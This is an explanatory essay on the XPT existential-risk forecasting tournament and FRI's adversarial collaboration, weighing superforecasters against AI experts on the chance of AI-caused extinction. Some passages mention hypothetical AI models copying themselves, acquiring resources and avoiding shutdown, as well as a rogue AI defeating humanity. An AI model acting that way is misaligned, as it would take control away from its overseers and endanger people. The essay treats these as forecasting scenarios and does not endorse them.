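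People weren't free to make some arguments about biological risks. The biology expert rated these risks higher than the superforecasters did, largely because advances in synthetic biology had created new ways to kill many people. But FRI restricted discussion of information that could help someone cause a disaster, and the expert gave this as part of the reason for failing to persuade the superforecasters. The restriction may have widened the gap on biology, but it doesn't explain the gap on AI, where both sides could describe their scenarios freely.

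### A second attempt

FRI tested several of these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by people in the EA community, including staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and talked online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. XPT participants had typically spent dozens of hours too, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, but they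 had divided that time among many more subjects.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world population below 1 million or annual output below $1 trillion. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each median moved by a fifth, leaving the concerned group's about 170 times as high as the sceptics'. These shifts overstate the effect of the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

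One of four explanations FRI considered for the disagreement was that people hadn't engaged properly or understood each other. Alexander had suggested something similar about the XPT, arguing that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on many other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this explanation in the new study, because participants put in many hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger acknowledged that critics can always ask for more hours, but saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

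Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events by 2030 should bring them closer together. Participants proposed questions, called cruxes, and FRI asked how each possible answer would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics would worry more if such a model were found, but Karger said they gave this only about a 1% chance. The concerned group would worry less if none had been found by 2030.

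Strong cruxes are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect it to bring their forecasts closer on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% if some event happened and 29.7% if it didn't, and a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Each thinks their event has a 20% chance of happening. Suppose it is the same event. If it happens, the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to less than 3, but if it doesn't, the gap grows to about 29. The average gap, weighted by those chances, is still 24 points. A useful crux therefore requires them to disagree about the near future, and the XPT had found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about it.

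The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups. A strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That might reflect social pressure, though FRI thought it more likely that people would see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

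FRI found much better evidence that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both thought that AI able to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The concerned gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

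Those last two figures may overstate how much of the disagreement is about timing, because the 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes, including a 50% fall in population and very low human wellbeing. Some sceptics may have given a high number because they found those outcomes more plausible than extinction. Asking about the same outcomes by 2100 would show how much difference this made. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also found the question about displacement hard to interpret, unsure, for instance, whether it included a future in which people take advice from AI systems that faithfully represent their interests.

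FRI also found support for the remaining explanation, that the groups had different views of the world in general. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

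### Does it matter that FRI chose sceptics?

An EA Forum commenter objected to treating the superforecasters in this study as clever people with no reason to be biased. FRI had selected them for thinking the risk was low, so failing to convince them is different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random. A sceptical participant replied that it is still informative that people spent so many hours on the arguments without changing their minds.

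Selection seems to explain the size of the starting gap, which FRI created on purpose by recruiting from both extremes. It doesn't necessarily explain why people's views moved so little, since people with extreme views have plenty of room to become more moderate. But the sceptics may have been sceptical because they had already heard the main arguments and rejected them, in which case another 80 hours of similar arguments would do little to persuade them. Likewise, the concerned participants may have already heard and rejected the main counterarguments. To learn how persuasive the arguments are to people who haven't made up their minds, FRI would need to recruit forecasters without regard to their views on AI.

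### Confirmation or different assumptions?

In the 2025 journal version of the XPT results, Karger and colleagues proposed a psychological explanation. They thought the lack of agreement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence about the distant future impartially, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they don't expect feedback that could embarrass them. They cited two findings in support. People who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

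Different starting assumptions could also explain the first finding. Someone who thinks AI progress will compound and someone who thinks it will level off can agree about the next three years but disagree enormously about 2100, without either being biased. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris when he said that it is hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near the start.

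Impartial reasoning doesn't guarantee agreement either. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, people multiply their odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% both learn something that is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. They should move to about 0.76% and 5.8%. Both would have updated correctly, but the expert's estimate would still be nearly eight times the superforecaster's. To close the gap, they would have to interpret some of the evidence differently, or one of them would need to know something the other didn't.

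The second finding is better evidence for bias because FRI was paying for accurate predictions of other people's forecasts, and those who overestimated them lost money. But people who know little about others' views may reasonably use their own as a clue. The mistake is harder to excuse in anyone who made it after months of reading their opponents' arguments. Both findings concern people who were worried about AI, but the superforecasters didn't move much either.

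An experiment could help separate the two explanations. FRI could ask people the same question about 2100 and tell a random half that reviewers would soon grade how fairly they had treated the opposing arguments, with participants' real names attached to the grades. If people had been looking for support for their own views because nobody would check their reasoning, that half should read more from the other side and give less extreme forecasts. If they start from different assumptions, the announcement should change their forecasts little.

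## Whose forecasts deserve more weight, given what has happened since?

When FRI published the results in July 2023, Scott Alexander thought there was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. That was 11 times the AI experts' median and almost 90 times the superforecasters'. In a post that became the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he asked whether someone in his position was allowed to disagree. He could usually excuse people for rejecting expert opinion when the experts understood little about prediction or had no reason to be accurate. FRI had taken those excuses away by bringing in superforecasters and offering money, and he joked that it could have designed the study to make him sweat. (He was a little generous about the money, since FRI didn't pay people for their own forecasts about 2100.)

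Alexander considered two ways to respond to the panel's opinion. On the inside view, you change your mind only if you find the opinion convincing, but someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax can sincerely follow the same rule. On the outside view, you defer even if you aren't persuaded, because most people who overrule experts turn out to be wrong. One compromise he suggested was to act mostly on the outside view, as a good citizen would, but to tell people your unadjusted inside-view estimate. If everyone published estimates already adjusted towards everyone else's, readers would count the same opinions twice.

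One of his readers proposed judging experts by their knowledge, the difficulty of the task and their track record. Pilots pass easily because they land planes all the time. Professional stock-pickers know far more about the market than most of us, but the commenter said their picks do no better than chance. By this test, nobody's forecasts of extinction deserve much deference. Another reader concluded that extinction is unpredictable, and that reciprocal scoring can't fix a tournament whose forecasts nobody could ever check. That may be right, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on the risk, and any decision implies some estimate of how likely it is.

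### The case for the superforecasters

An EA Forum commenter argued that forecasting AI extinction is partly a geopolitical exercise, because a rogue AI would have to win some kind of struggle with humanity. People who build language models are experts in software, not in weapons or in how governments respond to threats. The commenter would trust them on what the next model could do, but not on whether it could conquer the planet with nanomachines in a month.

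A superforecaster with a PhD in machine learning gave a more detailed argument on Astral Codex Ten. They said society would probably hand dangerous jobs to AI slowly, since personal computers took decades to show up in productivity statistics and armed forces still kept a human involved in drone targeting. An AI that killed the people maintaining its power plants would also need machines that could already do their work, and competing AI systems might obstruct each other. Better AI scores in mathematics or programming wouldn't refute these arguments.

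Specialists may also overestimate risks because of what they spend their time thinking about. Another commenter suggested that someone who knows 100 things about a system, 10 of which could go badly wrong, will be more worried than someone who knows only the outline. This seems especially likely if their job is to look for failures.

The tournament provided one statistical argument for the lower forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with high reciprocal scores, who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. For extinction by 2050, they gave 0.08%, compared with 1.1%. The top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. A fifth of the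 AI experts is only about six people, but the pattern held within both groups and for other risks.

FRI had some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it didn't know whether this extends to long-range ones. It also warned that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their advantage may have come from knowing one another.

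That doesn't explain the pattern among the experts, which might instead arise because people often guess what others think by starting from their own view. An expert who believes the risk is 1% and guesses this way will come fairly close to both groups' medians, while one who believes it is 30% will miss both widely and get a bad score, even if 30% is right. This would fit Karger and colleagues' finding that strong believers in AI risk tended to overestimate other people's forecasts. The link between high scores and low forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the low forecasts are correct.

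### Can short-run skill carry over to AI?

Those who side with the experts often start by arguing that generalists pick up less about AI from ordinary life than they do about geopolitics. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that most people have followed geopolitics in the news for years and have a passable model of it. Wars and elections also have enough precedents to provide base rates, or how often similar events have happened. AI is more technical and has few good precedents, which makes the outside view less useful.

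The evidence that superforecasters generally beat experts is also weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research review, found surprisingly few studies comparing the two. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review called it a common misconception that superforecasters had outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%. Commenters on the EA Forum post *tetlock on low ai xrisk* explained that this comparison had used the Good Judgment Project's algorithm to combine the amateurs' forecasts, but a thinly traded prediction market to combine the experts'. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

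Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), gave several reasons to doubt that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run questions about AI. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. He noted that people get better at short-run forecasting by predicting, checking and correcting themselves, which they can't do often when each question takes decades to resolve. They may also learn habits that mislead them over longer periods, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than they think, which is useful when forecasting the next year but may be badly wrong over the next fifty.

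His best example was a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it takes 50 years to arrive, and until it does, a forecaster who says 2% every year has a worse record than one who says roughly zero. After ten years, there is still an 82% chance that the forecaster who says roughly zero is ahead.

The squared-error rule that forecasting tournaments commonly use also barely penalizes forecasters for confusing one small probability with another. Reporting p when the true chance is q adds an average of (p − q)² to the penalty for reporting q. If the true chance is 3%, a forecast of 0.38% adds about 0.0007. A forecast of 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, nearly 15 times as much. A person could therefore become a superforecaster by doing well on questions with middling probabilities while being very bad at telling 3% from 0.38%, the difference at issue in the disagreement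 about AI extinction. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had managed a superforecaster in the Good Judgment Project recalled that this person often gave 0% to realistic possibilities because they were "just not going to happen".

Good forecasters also disagree with each other, so deferring to them means choosing which ones to trust. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using a definition based on a demanding Turing test, which checks whether judges can tell a machine from a person. Three months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given 1%, using a different definition of AGI.

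Some of Sempere's evidence counts against the experts too. He thought that probably nobody in AI was considering the correct hypothesis, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, had failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He also quoted Dan Luu's review of futurists' old predictions, which found that those who applied one big idea to everything did badly, while the relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. That favours experts, but only those who check their past predictions.

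### What the first results show

The first sign that the superforecasters might have been wrong came almost immediately, from a question about how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. By the time FRI published these numbers, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which seemed to have cost roughly $60 million to train, though outsiders were very unsure of the figure.

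An EA Forum commenter warned against making too much of this, because low forecasts tend to fail before high ones. One expensive project can show at any time that a forecast of $35 million was too low, but nobody can know that a forecast of $500 million was too high until the deadline. Someone on Astral Codex Ten took the high spending as a sign that progress had been harder to achieve than expected, though benchmark results are better evidence of that than budgets are.

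The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises its 2025 check of 38 resolved questions out of 172, counting each date as a separate question. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on benchmarks of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

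| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better every time, but they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters also both underestimated progress on MATH and similar benchmarks in an earlier experiment, which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023.

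The two groups were about equally accurate overall, even though the experts did better on AI, partly because the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' advantage on AI might therefore reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect their own technologies to improve quickly, which happened to be right for AI. But the climate forecasts came from different specialists, so their errors don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky.

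The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both beat the educated members of the public whom FRI surveyed, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

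The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy with how worried they were about the long run, and the correlations were all close to zero. This undercuts the argument from reciprocal scores, which depends on better forecasters being less worried. It also gives no support to those who hoped that better forecasters would be more worried.

### The AGI timelines in late 2026

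The tournament's questions about AGI haven't resolved. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, though only five of them answered.

Participants also forecast when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as an AI, answer difficult questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5% chance before 2035. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a 5% chance before 2029.

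By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has progressed from Olympiad problems to open problems in research mathematics. The programming and question-answering requirements no longer look demanding. With eight years left, a 5% chance of meeting all the requirements by 2035 looks much too low. The experts' dates look better, though they may also be too late. But developers have little commercial reason to make a general-purpose system learn an old Atari game, so the question could resolve long after AI reaches the level of capability it was meant to test for.

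The superforecasters look less wrong about AI's effect on the economy. Hadshar reports that in the closing survey they gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, while domain experts gave 20%. The survey's definition required AI that can fully substitute for human labour, which doesn't exist yet. Superforecasters also gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year this century. The median was 25% among five AI experts during the tournament, but 5% among the 23 domain experts who answered the same question in the closing survey. World output is still growing far more slowly than that, so growth so far doesn't count against the superforecasters' estimate. The gap between the two expert medians is also a reminder that a median of five people tells us little.

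### How much should the errors change?

Thomas Larsen argued on LessWrong that superforecasters' views on AI are basically no reason to change one's own. According to one of his critics, Larsen has a better record on AI than most superforecasters. He would defer to people with a visible track record in the exact field, people whom the field had strongly selected for being right, as mathematics does, people who kept making correct arguments he hadn't thought of, or someone honest and much smarter than him. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI. Their benchmark forecasts were poor, and the arguments he had heard from them relied on base rates, such as the rarity of extinctions caused by new technology. Larsen thought AI was better compared to a smarter new species than to an ordinary new technology.

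A professional forecaster endorsed Larsen's post, and a former employee of Metaculus, a forecasting website, described giving up on forecasting AI for similar reasons. Larsen also mentioned a contest on AI progress in which the top scorers he recognised were specialists in AI risk. He admitted that relying on names he recognised was biased, and that he didn't know whether any superforecasters had entered.

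In the best reply in the thread, a commenter accepted that the benchmark results should lower superforecasters' standing but asked by how much. Forecasting AI's effects on the world requires knowledge of AI models, regulation and how technologies spread, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. Beating superforecasters at predicting benchmarks doesn't show that the rest of someone's worldview is right. The commenter also accused Larsen of using his own views about AI to dismiss people who disagree with them. Larsen answered that it is legitimate to decide whether to defer to people by judging whether their arguments are correct, and that the real dispute was over which base rate to use. Choosing the base rate does seem to be most of the problem, because someone who starts with past technologies and someone who starts with species that met a more intelligent competitor can both claim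 to be taking the outside view.

The person replying wanted someone to calculate how far to update, and the XPT's own numbers allow a rough calculation. If you start out trusting the two groups equally, your estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is the average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, or about 1.7%. On the four AI outcomes, the experts gave an average of about 2.5 times as much probability to what happened. If you treat these outcomes as a single piece of evidence, because all four depended on how fast language models improved, you would now give the experts 2.5 times as much weight as the superforecasters, and your estimate would rise to 2.3%. If you treat the four as independent, which is far too generous to the experts, the ratio becomes about 65 to 1 and your estimate rises to just under 3%.

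So even giving the XPT's experts all the weight wouldn't bring an estimate close to Alexander's 33%. That would take evidence for a view that neither group's median represents. The benchmarks provide some, because both groups underestimated progress, and a forecaster who expected faster progress than either group did would have been more accurate. But someone who correctly predicted rapid progress could still be wrong about extinction.

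That calculation also assumes that being right about the pace of AI makes someone equally credible about its dangers, which is doubtful. In the closing survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 only to 1%, while the experts' rose to 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AGI is coming soon could therefore raise their forecast several times over and still be far less worried than the experts. The benchmark results count most against people who gave low forecasts because they thought AI progress was hype. They count much less against the superforecaster with the machine-learning PhD, whose doubts were about power plants, slow adoption and the difficulty of killing everyone. But very capable AI might also speed up the automation of the physical world, which would weaken some of those doubts.

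More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will help in judging the forecasts about timelines but hardly at all in judging those about extinction. The experts gave extinction by 2030 a 0.02% chance and the superforecasters 0.0001%. If humanity survives to 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.0002 to 1.

Surveying both of the original groups again would be more informative. The closest thing so far is FRI's adversarial collaboration in 2023, but FRI picked its participants for their opposing views, and the study predates most of the progress described above. FRI has since announced a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' predictions about AI progress, but FRI doesn't appear to have asked either group the XPT's extinction question again. A new survey would also test a 2023 prediction by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten that the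 median superforecaster would keep finding reasons to expect little impact from AI, even as it automated more human tasks.
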